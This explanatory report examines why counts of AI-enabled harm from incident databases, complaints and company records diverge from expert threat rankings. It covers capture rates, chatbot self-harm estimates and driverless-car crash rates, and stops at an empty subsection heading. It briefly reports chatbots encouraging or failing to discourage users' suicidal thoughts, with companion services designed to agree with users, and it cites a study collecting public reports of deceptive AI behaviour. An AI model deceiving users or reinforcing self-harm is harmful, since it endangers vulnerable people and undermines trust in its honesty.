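# Why counts of AI-enabled harm differ from expert threat rankings, and what each can be trusted to show

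## What is counted, what is ranked and how harm becomes a number

AI-enabled harm is harm to people, property or institutions in which an AI system played a part. People cause much of it by using AI to clone a relative's voice to extract money, make fake sexual images of a real person, automate parts of a cyberattack, or fabricate and circulate a video of a candidate. In other cases the AI system itself does the damage, as when a self-driving car hits a cyclist or a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts. Governments, insurers and researchers want to know which of these harms are large and which are growing, but their answers differ depending on which sources they use.

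No authority keeps a full count of AI-enabled harm. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law cover only some companies and some kinds of harm, and neither law requires authorities to publish the reports they receive. The public has to rely on six kinds of evidence instead.

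Incident databases collect reports of individual events, mostly from the news. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, maintained by volunteers and a small editorial team, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Complaint data are reports that victims choose to file with police, regulators or consumer agencies, for example through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victim surveys ask a sample of people whether anyone harmed them, even if they never complained. Company records come from the firms that build AI systems or run the platforms on which people use them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Threat rankings list risks in order, based on the judgment of experts, practitioners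 or executives. Forecasts are predictions with a date attached, so they can be checked later.

### Incidents, hazards and the part AI played

An incident is a recorded event in which AI reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet. These definitions are rough and usage varies. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

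The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called this definition "eventy" because a risk has to turn into an event before it counts. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the current handbook for the database's editors, adds that a near harm qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the injury. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

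The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, directly or indirectly, and counts breaches of human rights and intellectual property rights as harms. Events that could plausibly lead to harm are hazards. A near miss may therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard in the OECD monitor. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Differences in how the two gather and group news stories also contribute to the roughly sixfold gap in incidents, so any quoted "number of AI incidents" depends heavily on which database it comes from.

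Attribution means deciding whether AI was involved in a harm or, more strictly, whether the harm would have happened without it. Atherton and McGregor use a version of the stricter standard, telling editors to ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. A fraudulent email that a chatbot only tidied up would probably fail this test. For cyberattacks on banks, Mengesha and colleagues counted any use of AI by the attacker, and assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector qualify. Two analysts who agree on the facts of the same break-ins could therefore report that AI was behind almost all of them or very few, depending on the standard they use.

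Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven, conversations held or scam attempts received. Harm divided by exposure gives the harm rate. Reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but miles driven more than tripled by Mengesha and colleagues' estimate, so the crash rate fell. Exposure is much harder to measure for deliberate harms, because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failures leave no record. An analyst can instead use the number of people a scammer could reach, but that number hardly changes from year to year because nearly all American adults already use the internet.

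### Past events and future risks

Databases, complaints, surveys and company records cover harm that has already happened and that somebody noticed. Threat rankings cover possible future harm, and usually combine how likely it is with how bad it would be. This is the central mismatch between the two, and it would remain even if every count were perfect.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. In it, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on the probability and severity of harm over the next five years. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked respondents to rate the likely severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. Neither group was asked how many times any harm had occurred.

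Experts in the Delphi study estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post by the study's team, defines catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Even if a 10% estimate for one risk is correct, there is a 90% chance that the five years will pass with no catastrophe from it to record. Atherton and McGregor also instruct database editors to leave out forecasts and speculative scenarios, so a risk is not recorded before it leads to an actual event.

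Small, common harms produce the opposite disagreement. The AI Incident Database includes corrected court filings and unjustified account suspensions, and each adds one to the total, as a death does. An expert who gives any weight to severity will rank a thousand such filings well below a risk that has produced no incidents. So a harm can be at the top of a count and near the bottom of a ranking without either being wrong. Mistakes do occur, though, and those in the counts arise mostly between the event and its entry in the database.

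### Six filters between an event and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe that passage as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with the database's scope. An event that fails to pass any one of them is not counted. The filters are easier to understand through an invented case, in which a retired man sends his savings to a caller who speaks in his daughter's voice.

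The victim first has to discover the harm. One conversation with his daughter will expose this kind of fraud, so it tends to be detected. Slower harms often go unnoticed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, identifies growing dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional dysregulation as harms that rarely produce a discrete event to report.

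Somebody then has to recognise that AI was involved. The man may think the caller was a good mimic, or that the line was bad. The problem also arises outside fraud. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched the social network X for public reports of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, notes that less technical users may see such behaviour without realising it is worth mentioning.

The third filter is recording, since a trace of the harm has to exist and survive. The man's bank will have kept details of the transfer, but probably nobody recorded the call. The surviving evidence therefore shows a payment but not the part AI played in it.

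Next, someone has to report what happened. The man may tell nobody, perhaps out of shame. In American surveys from 2005 to 2017 that Mengesha and colleagues cite, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. Professional developers may also be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality, as *Scheming in the wild* points out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), warns that its counts "track who publishes". Vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, and one independent research site supplies the largest block of its records.

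Fifth, the database has to pick up the report. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they come across, and the OECD monitor works from a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. If the man complains to the police and no journalist writes about him, his case will very probably reach neither. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) concluded more generally that volunteer reporting does not guarantee a complete record.

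The last test is scope. If the man's story does reach an editor, it should pass, because it involves a specific event, a loss, and a cloned voice on which the fraud depended. A police statement that hundreds of families lost money to cloned voices last year would be better evidence about scale, but it might well fail, since Atherton and McGregor normally exclude aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events. Other catalogues set different limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* leaves out non-generative systems that rank people or decide their eligibility for something, so it cannot support general claims about automated discrimination.

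Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". They give no formula for the funnel, but the arithmetic is that of a product:

recorded count = real events × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the pass rate at one filter, meaning the share of the events arriving there that get through. Because each rate covers only the events that survived the earlier filters, the formula does not require the filters to be independent. A victim who recognises a cloned voice may be likelier to report it, and that simply raises p₄. The product of all six rates is the capture rate, the share of real harmful events that end up in the count. And since real events equal exposure times the harm rate, one can also write:

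recorded count = exposure × harm rate × capture rate

A rise in the recorded count can come from any of the three terms on the right. More people may be using AI, each use may have become more dangerous, or more of the harm may be coming to light.

The formula assumes one record per event, but databases can overcount or undercount events. Two records may describe the same event under different headlines. A composite entry, which describes a pattern or many cases at once, may represent hundreds of victims but add only one to the count. Occasionally, a record concerns an event that did not involve AI, such as a genuine video that an unreliable detector marked as fake.

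### How the order reverses

Small pass rates multiplied together can reverse the order of two harms. In an invented example, harm A is common and private, such as sexual deepfakes of people who are not famous, with 100,000 cases a year. Harm B is rare and public, such as collisions of self-driving cars, with 500 cases a year. For simplicity, no cases of either harm are lost to recording or scope.

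| Stage | Harm A: pass rate | Harm A: events left | Harm B: pass rate | Harm B: events left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | | 100,000 | | 500 |
| Detection | 0.9 | 90,000 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 72,000 | 1 | 450 |
| Disclosure | 0.02 | 1,440 | 0.5 | 225 |
| Capture by the database | 0.01 | about 14 | 0.2 | 45 |

In this imagined world A is 200 times as common as B, but the database holds about three times as many records of B. The capture rate is 9% for B and 0.0144% for A, a ratio of 625. The order flips whenever the ratio between the capture rates exceeds the ratio between the true numbers, and here 625 is well over 200. Disclosure contributes a factor of 25 to the 625, capture by the database 20, and attribution only 1.25. The result is also sensitive to single assumptions. If one in ten victims of A came forward instead of one in fifty, A would leave 72 records and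 the true order would return.

Anyone who knew the pass rates could correct the distortion by dividing each count by its pass rate. One record of A represents roughly 6,900 real cases, while one record of B represents 11. Hardly anyone knows the pass rates for AI harms, so a field that has worked on the same problem for decades is a useful comparison.

A case of food poisoning enters American statistics only if the patient sees a doctor and gives a sample, and a laboratory then tests for the right organism, finds it and reports it. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated how many cases are missed at each step and corrected the count for each organism. Laboratories confirmed 5,069 cases of *E. coli* O157, a dangerous strain, and 811 of *Clostridium perfringens*, which mostly causes a short illness. After correction, the estimates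 were about 86,200 foodborne illnesses a year from O157 and about 889,000 from *C. perfringens*, roughly ten times as many.

*Listeria* infection is rare and often grave. It had 779 confirmed cases, almost as many as *C. perfringens*, but these represent only about 1,250 illnesses, because the researchers assumed that nine in ten people with an invasive infection seek care. *C. perfringens* ranks higher by illnesses, with hundreds of times as many, but *Listeria* ranks higher by deaths, with 172 a year compared with 41.

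These corrections add uncertainty. The records for *C. perfringens* come only from outbreaks, and the researchers multiplied them by about 29 to account for unreported cases and again by about 38 for undiagnosed cases, using a multiplier borrowed from *Salmonella*. The resulting 90% interval runs from 19,300 to 3.09 million illnesses. It overlaps with the interval for *E. coli* O157, so that reversal depends on the central estimates. The estimate for *C. perfringens* remains above that for *Listeria* across the whole range.

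Capture rates also differ between places. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* cites estimates, with large uncertainties, that there are 47 real cases of *Campylobacter* infection for each reported one in the European Union as a whole, and 40,000 in Bulgaria. But capture rates can be high, and Wei and Heim cite a study which found that about 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. The regulator receives reports from the main reporting system and at least ten others, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

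### Which harms get through

Mengesha and colleagues sort harms by how likely they are to enter a public database. Those that enter easily are sudden, dramatic and novel, with an obvious AI component and an identifiable victim who speaks English and has the means to complain. Harms are also more likely to be recorded if they occur in a regulated sector or involve a fashionable subject. The paper's examples are an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a statement from the company, and a fatal autonomous vehicle crash that a regulator investigates.

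In the middle they put harms that leave a record but are hard to attribute or get disclosed, such as algorithmic bias revealed through litigation, or terrorism cases that governments keep quiet. At the bottom they put harms that are slow, subtle, diffuse or hard to attribute, especially where the people affected are poor or far away and no institution keeps a record. They imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

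The deliberate harms that fill most threat rankings go uncounted for different reasons. A fake video of a candidate is public and its well-known target has good reason to denounce it, so it should usually be reported and counted. A victim who finds a sexual deepfake of themselves usually knows it is fabricated, so the likelier obstacle is that they don't report it. The victim of a cyberattack sees the intrusion but rarely the attacker's tools, which makes it hard to attribute the attack to AI, and a company may prefer to say nothing. Differences between the raw counts of these harms therefore largely reflect how easily each is recognized as involving AI and how often victims report it.

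Several teams have separately reached this conclusion. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what companies told investors about them, concludes that databases overrepresent large AI firms in the English-speaking world. Atherton and McGregor say much the same of their own collection, and add that it overrepresents wealthy countries and spectacular events. But these are informed judgments about how news works, and hardly anyone has measured the effect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* and *The Agent Incident Registry* did not code the country of their incidents, and the latter describes its dependence on English-language sources as a plausible mechanism for bias, not a measured result. The direction of the bias is fairly safe to assume, but its size is mostly unknown, so nobody can simply scale up the counts to correct for it.

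### Levels and trends

An unknown capture rate ruins any claim about the level of a harm. It need not ruin a claim about growth. If the count in each year is the number of real events times the capture rate for that year, then:

count₂ ÷ count₁ = (events₂ ÷ events₁) × (capture₂ ÷ capture₁)

When the capture rate stays the same, the last bracket equals one and drops out. Suppose harm A in the example above grows from 100,000 cases to 150,000. The expected number of records grows from 14.4 to 21.6. Cases and records both rise by half, even though the database misses more than 99.9% of the victims in both years. Mengesha and colleagues base their method on this property. They compare two periods and set aside the absolute scale, provided the way of measuring stays fixed.

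The cancellation removes steady bias but not random variation, which is proportionally larger when a low capture rate leaves few cases to count. If cases reach the database independently, a count of about 14 will vary by 4 or so in either direction by chance, so a rise from 14 to 22 is weak evidence of any underlying change.

A changing capture rate is a much worse problem. Harm A could have 100,000 real cases in both years, while people recognise AI in 40% of the cases they detect in the first year and, after a good deal of publicity, in 80% in the second. The number of records would then double from about 7 to about 14, although the harm had not changed. The count can just as easily stay flat while the harm doubles, if newspapers report half as large a share of the cases.

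Changes in some filters can raise the count more than changes in others. If people already recognise AI in 80% of cases, better recognition can add at most a quarter to the count, because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%. If victims disclose only 2% of cases, disclosure could in principle rise fiftyfold. When victims mostly keep a harm to themselves, a campaign that persuades them to speak may produce a steep curve that doesn't show how many people suffered.

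A trend can also change because the correction for missed cases changes. Most American clinical laboratories adopted new rapid tests for gut infections after 2013, and these detected cases that the older cultures would have missed. The estimate for foodborne *Campylobacter* illness rose from 845,000 a year in the 2011 figures to 1.87 million in those for 2019. Scallan Walter and colleagues say that the new tests and better methods may have contributed to the increase. Their multiplier for undiagnosed cases also rose from 30 to 53 between the two estimates, so a large part of the apparent growth came from a revised view of how many cases earlier estimates had missed.

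Several of the filters that determine which AI harms get counted are probably changing at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents that compares an index of incidents with the growth of use, describes two opposing trends in reporting to the AI Incident Database. Public attention tends to grow with use and brings in more reports, which makes wider use look more harmful than it is. Meanwhile, as AI becomes routine, failures that would have made headlines a few years ago get no coverage. The paper offers only a suspicion that the second effect is much stronger. AI companies' disclosures have a similar weakness, because a firm that invests in detection will find more abuse, and its criteria for reporting may change over time.

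A count can also change because the counting method changes. In November 2024 the OECD monitor replaced its machine-learning classifier with large language models, and its staff have been reclassifying earlier events with the new method to keep the series consistent. Without that work, any jump in the count at the end of 2024 could as easily come from the new classifier as from a real increase in events.

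If growing attention to AI raises the capture rate for two harms by the same factor, both counts will rise faster than the harms themselves, but the harm that is growing faster will still have the faster-growing count. Attention seldom spreads that evenly, because a single widely reported suicide or robotaxi crash sends reporters looking for similar cases.

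## Incident databases built from news reports

Most public counts of AI incidents start with news stories. Companies usually know much more about how their systems fail, but they have reason not to disclose it. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company that writes down how its product hurt someone may have to hand that document to the other side in a lawsuit. McGregor, who began building the AI Incident Database in late 2018, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. Eight years later they mostly have not, so the database and the OECD monitor still depend on what journalists publish.

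### How a story becomes an incident

Anyone can send an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Besides sending in articles they come across, some contributors set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search the foreign press. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors, so the contents of the database depend heavily on what a few people read.

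Editors then decide whether a report describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. A story that runs for months should add reports without adding incidents. Matching takes more work as the collection grows, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would show editors which existing incidents a new submission resembles.

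The OECD monitor receives its news in clusters of articles about the same event, and a language model labels each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The software processes the news in a rolling four-day window, so two articles about one event may become two incidents if they appear more than four days apart. Suppose a newspaper reports a death in March, the family sues in June, and the company settles the following January. The AI Incident Database should group the reports under one incident, but the OECD monitor could record three incidents. Mengesha and colleagues also found that the monitor's filters let through trend stories and warnings about possible weaknesses, which describe no particular event. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way to compare harms by severity, instead used the AIAAIC Repository, another hand-edited collection, partly because language models replace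 expert annotators in the OECD data.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and label each incident by type of risk, possible causes and severity across ten categories of harm. Human annotators had classified far fewer incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, of which the two main classification schemes covered 214 and 188. MIT reports that its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but warns that some labels are wrong and that any trend is only indicative. Because the tracker doesn't collect its own incidents, it has the same gaps as the database and can't provide an independent estimate of how much harm there is.

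### Why the totals differ

In spring 2026 the OECD monitor had roughly six times as many entries as the volunteer database, partly because it draws on far more news and so includes real events that the volunteers overlook. But its short window also splits single events into several entries, and some of its entries are not events at all, so the gap does not mean that volunteers miss five harms out of six. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used an earlier snapshot, in which the volunteer database held 1,200 entries and the OECD monitor held 7,027. The ratio was nearly the same, as one would expect if the gap comes from the methods.

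The newest totals are in *Whose Risks Count?*, which combined both databases with the AIAAIC Repository as of early September 2026. A language model first discarded OECD records that described no actual harm or in which AI played no part. The researchers then compared similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, and the model grouped those describing the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016, of which 2,872 came from the two hand-edited collections and 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The monitor still supplies about two-thirds of the incidents after this cleaning, so duplicates and irrelevant stories explain only part of the gap.

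Some duplicates probably remain, because the model was told to keep records separate when unsure rather than risk erasing an incident by wrongly merging two. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* gives a similar total of 9,705, but that figure adds up the entries in all three collections without merging them, so one event can be counted three times.

Deliberate misuse accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%). In 1,706 of these, the records name no organisation that supplied or deployed the AI system. The databases can therefore show that people report a good deal of AI-enabled fraud and deception, but they often can't show which system was used.

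Annual counts can also place a harm in a later year than the one in which it began. In the merged data, where records give both the date a harm began and the date in the database, the median gap is 117 days. For a quarter of these incidents, it is at least 485 days. An increase in the count for 2025 may therefore include a fair amount of harm that began in 2023 or 2024.

### One entry, many victims

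Paeth and colleagues describe several composite entries that their editing rules could not easily split. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and editors could have treated each family as a separate incident. Another covers an American investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Press reports often give too little technical detail to distinguish these crashes.

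Journalists make the problem worse when they report separate events as one larger story. A disinformation campaign may involve many individual fakes, but if newspapers describe only the campaign, the database's editors can't record each fake separately.

An analyst can estimate how many cases each composite describes instead of counting it as one, but a single composite can then dominate the total. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they investigated whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous to people with suicidal thoughts.

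### Chatbots and self-harm

They asked in how many conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It also estimated how many cases each entry described. These estimates totaled 2 cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

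Six of the twelve entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The other three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters; a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking; and an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The OpenAI and persona entries accounted for almost all of the jump.

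In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with a harm count of four. For the same question and year, the AI Incident Database gives a count of at least 10,014. Neither database is much use for measuring a trend. The researchers' software reports a trend only if both years have at least three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

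Mengesha and colleagues used the databases only as a lower limit and built their main estimate from other figures. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% of these users were American, then used ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. They then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Their yearly totals were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

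Mengesha and colleagues then used OpenAI's published tests to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly. The estimated rate was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these rates month by month gives 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while total harm rose by a factor of 1.7, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. They classify this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per exposure as "mitigating".

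### Can one company's figures stand for all chatbots?

User growth explains little of that fall. The calculation applies OpenAI's percentage for each month to that month's conversations, so harm divided by exposure is a weighted average of those percentages. User growth only gives the later months more weight. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models.

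Those tests used conversations that OpenAI describes as challenging, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. OpenAI gave some results only as graphs or relative changes, and it published none for models older than GPT-4o. Models also tend to respond worse as a conversation gets longer, although newer ones have improved. This matters because the people in the best-known suicide cases had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

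Applying these results to other companies' products adds more uncertainty. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and by May 2026 Google had not released the share of Gemini users who have such conversations. The direction of the result would probably be the same, though. If ChatGPT had two-thirds of the conversations in 2025, and every other chatbot still responded badly 60% of the time, there would have been about 5.1 million bad conversations that year, or 42% of the total, still well below 60%.

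The rise in total harm is less certain because it depends on the assumption that the 0.15% OpenAI published in October 2025 applied in every week since January 2024. If the true share had been 0.25% in 2024, there would have been about 4 million bad conversations in each year and no increase. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures for such rare events.

An average can also hide worse outcomes for one group. Most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion services such as Character.AI. These services are designed to agree with their users, and OpenAI's results may not apply well to these services. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, so a separate estimate for teenagers would be useful.

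Mengesha and colleagues note that the database matches point in the same direction as their estimate. This is weak support, since one of the two entries that produced the jump in the AI Incident Database is an OpenAI statement, apparently the same one that the 0.15% came from. The databases and the estimate also count different things. Most of the individual cases in the databases involve suicide or self-harm, while the 4 million are conversations in which a chatbot replied badly, and nobody knows how many of those led to an injury.

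To express their uncertainty, the researchers gave each harm estimate a 95% range from half to double its value, and each exposure estimate a range from two-thirds to one and a half times its value. They then drew random values from these ranges many times. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" (a rising rate with exposure that is not falling) 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. The same inputs imply roughly an 82% chance that the rate fell by more than 5%. The weight for "mitigating" is lower than that because the method is designed to move weight to "unclassifiable" when a direction is in doubt. All these percentages are best treated as a rough guide, because the researchers chose the ranges by judgment and drew harm and exposure independently even though they had calculated one from the other.

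### Driverless cars

Crashes of driverless cars are much easier to count. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds. These include crashes in which an airbag deployed, someone went to hospital or the car hit a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. Companies reported 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property without injuring anyone.

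The number of miles is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues estimated 57 million for 2024 by interpolating between annual figures from an industry association. For 2025 they used milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. Averaging the two shares gave 187 million miles. By these estimates, the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

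| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad chatbot conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share that went badly | 60% | about 33% | × 0.56 |
| Driverless-car crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

The evidence for the cars is much better, although the two cases look almost identical in the table. The cars' harm figures are counts of reported crashes, and the conclusion that the crash rate fell does not depend on the exact mileage. If Waymo's true share was 68%, driverless cars covered about 137 million miles in 2025 and had about 7.5 crashes per million miles. If it was 49%, they covered about 234 million miles and the rate was about 4.4. The rate would have stayed the same only if they had covered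 as few as 109 million miles.

Mandatory reports have their own errors. Several companies may report the same crash, and a first report can be incomplete. A report also doesn't establish that the automated system caused the crash. These problems affect the size of the count more than its trend, as long as the rules and the companies' reporting habits stay the same. Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 91% here.

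### Two cases they declined to classify

Mengesha and colleagues applied the same method to two deliberate harms, deepfake investment scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, but declined to classify either.

The incident databases had almost no entries on cyberattacks. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year, while the OECD monitor had three and four. The researchers turned to annual reports by Verizon, a telecommunications company that pools data on security breaches from investigators, insurers and police. Breaches in the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but those at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The fall probably reflects changes in who contributed data to Verizon, and firm size was unknown in most cases. No available source separated attacks that used AI from those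 that did not. To measure exposure, the researchers would also have needed the number of attempted attacks, including those that nobody noticed.

For deepfake investment scams, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025. The estimated range for the number of victims went from 13–1,101 to 23–970,166, which is again too wide to use. The FBI received more complaints about investment fraud in 2025, but its annual report had no section on AI before that year, so there is no earlier AI figure for comparison. Security companies have reported large increases in deepfakes, such as a 1,300% rise in attempted fraud against call centres, but these figures cover different events and periods.

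The researchers suspected that scam attempts and losses were both rising, with attempts rising faster, but they could not put usable numbers on either and reasonably declined to answer. Even a firm answer would have needed careful interpretation, because harm per attempt falls when attempts grow faster than losses. The method would then label deepfake scams "mitigating" even though losses were rising.

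### Novelty and routine

When a harm is new, each case brings follow-up stories, reports on lawsuits and articles about the wider trend, which can inflate a count. In the search for chatbot cases in the OECD monitor, matching entries grew almost tenfold between 2024 and 2025, but the number of cases behind them only rose from one to three.

Familiar harms can drop out of the news, and database rules can make the resulting undercount worse. The AI Incident Database has proposed filing some repeat cases as "variants", which Paeth and colleagues describe as incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. This makes sense for learning from failures, but if editors file repeats this way, the number of incidents can stay flat while the harm keeps spreading. McGregor says the database is still constantly refining its criteria for accepting reports, which is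 another reason to be careful with long-term trends.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compared incidents with usage across generative AI as a whole. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. The usage index combines the number of users and messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the period. The researchers recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell 44 times.

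Leaving out the AI Incident Database weakens the result more than any other single omission. The 2025 ratio is then 31% of its 2023 level instead of 20%, because the database grew more slowly than the other measures of incidents. The index cannot show whether generative AI became safer per use or newspapers lost interest in its ordinary failures. If harm per use stayed constant, the overall capture rate must have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level in two years. That would be a steep fall for lawsuits and company records, but it is harder to rule out for news coverage.

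### Estimating what both databases missed

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture–recapture, and in principle it can also estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed. If the first holds n₁ incidents, the second holds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

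N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose 600 incidents occur in a year and the first database holds 120 of them, or one in five. If the second database holds 100 that were collected independently of the first, about one in five of those, or 20, should also be in the first. The formula then gives 120 × 100 ÷ 20 = 600, the true total.

Now suppose newspapers covered only 200 of the 600 incidents, and both databases rely on those newspapers. The first database still holds 120 incidents, but that is now 60% of those the second could include. The expected overlap rises to 60, and the formula gives 120 × 100 ÷ 60 = 200. This estimate covers only the incidents that made the news and leaves out the other 400. If famous cases are more likely than obscure ones to enter both databases, the estimate will fall below 200.

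Errors in matching raise the estimate instead. If an analyst fails to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents, the overlap appears to be 40 and the estimate rises to 300. Duplicate records in the OECD monitor would also raise it by inflating n₂. An estimate could therefore look plausible simply because its errors cancel.

Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many sources, so the underestimate could be serious. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a merged dataset of aviation accidents, had an extreme version of this problem. Its creators planned to compare it with two global compilations and estimate how many accidents all three had missed. But the dataset already included both compilations, so any overlap would have come from importing them. They abandoned the estimate and concluded that modelling the dependence would not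 fix it. Comparing the AI Incident Database with MIT's tracker would fail in the same way, because every incident in the tracker comes from the database. That makes m equal to n₂, so the formula gives n₁, which would mean the database had missed nothing.

A better second list would be one that doesn't depend on news coverage, such as complaints to the police. Its records would also need enough detail for an analyst to tell when a complaint and a news story describe the same event.

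## Complaints to authorities and the difficulty of naming AI as the cause

The FBI has collected complaints about online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) since May 2000. Anyone who thinks a criminal has targeted them can fill in a form on its website, and police often tell victims to do so. Complaining is voluntary, and most fraud victims never do it. IC3's staff look for patterns in the complaints, alert banks that may still be able to freeze the money, and pass related complaints to police forces. The FBI publishes the totals once a year. These figures don't depend on journalists, so they avoid the main weakness of the incident databases.

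The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to include a section on AI. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of those complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The meaning of these percentages depends on how a complaint gets the AI label.

### How a complaint gets the label

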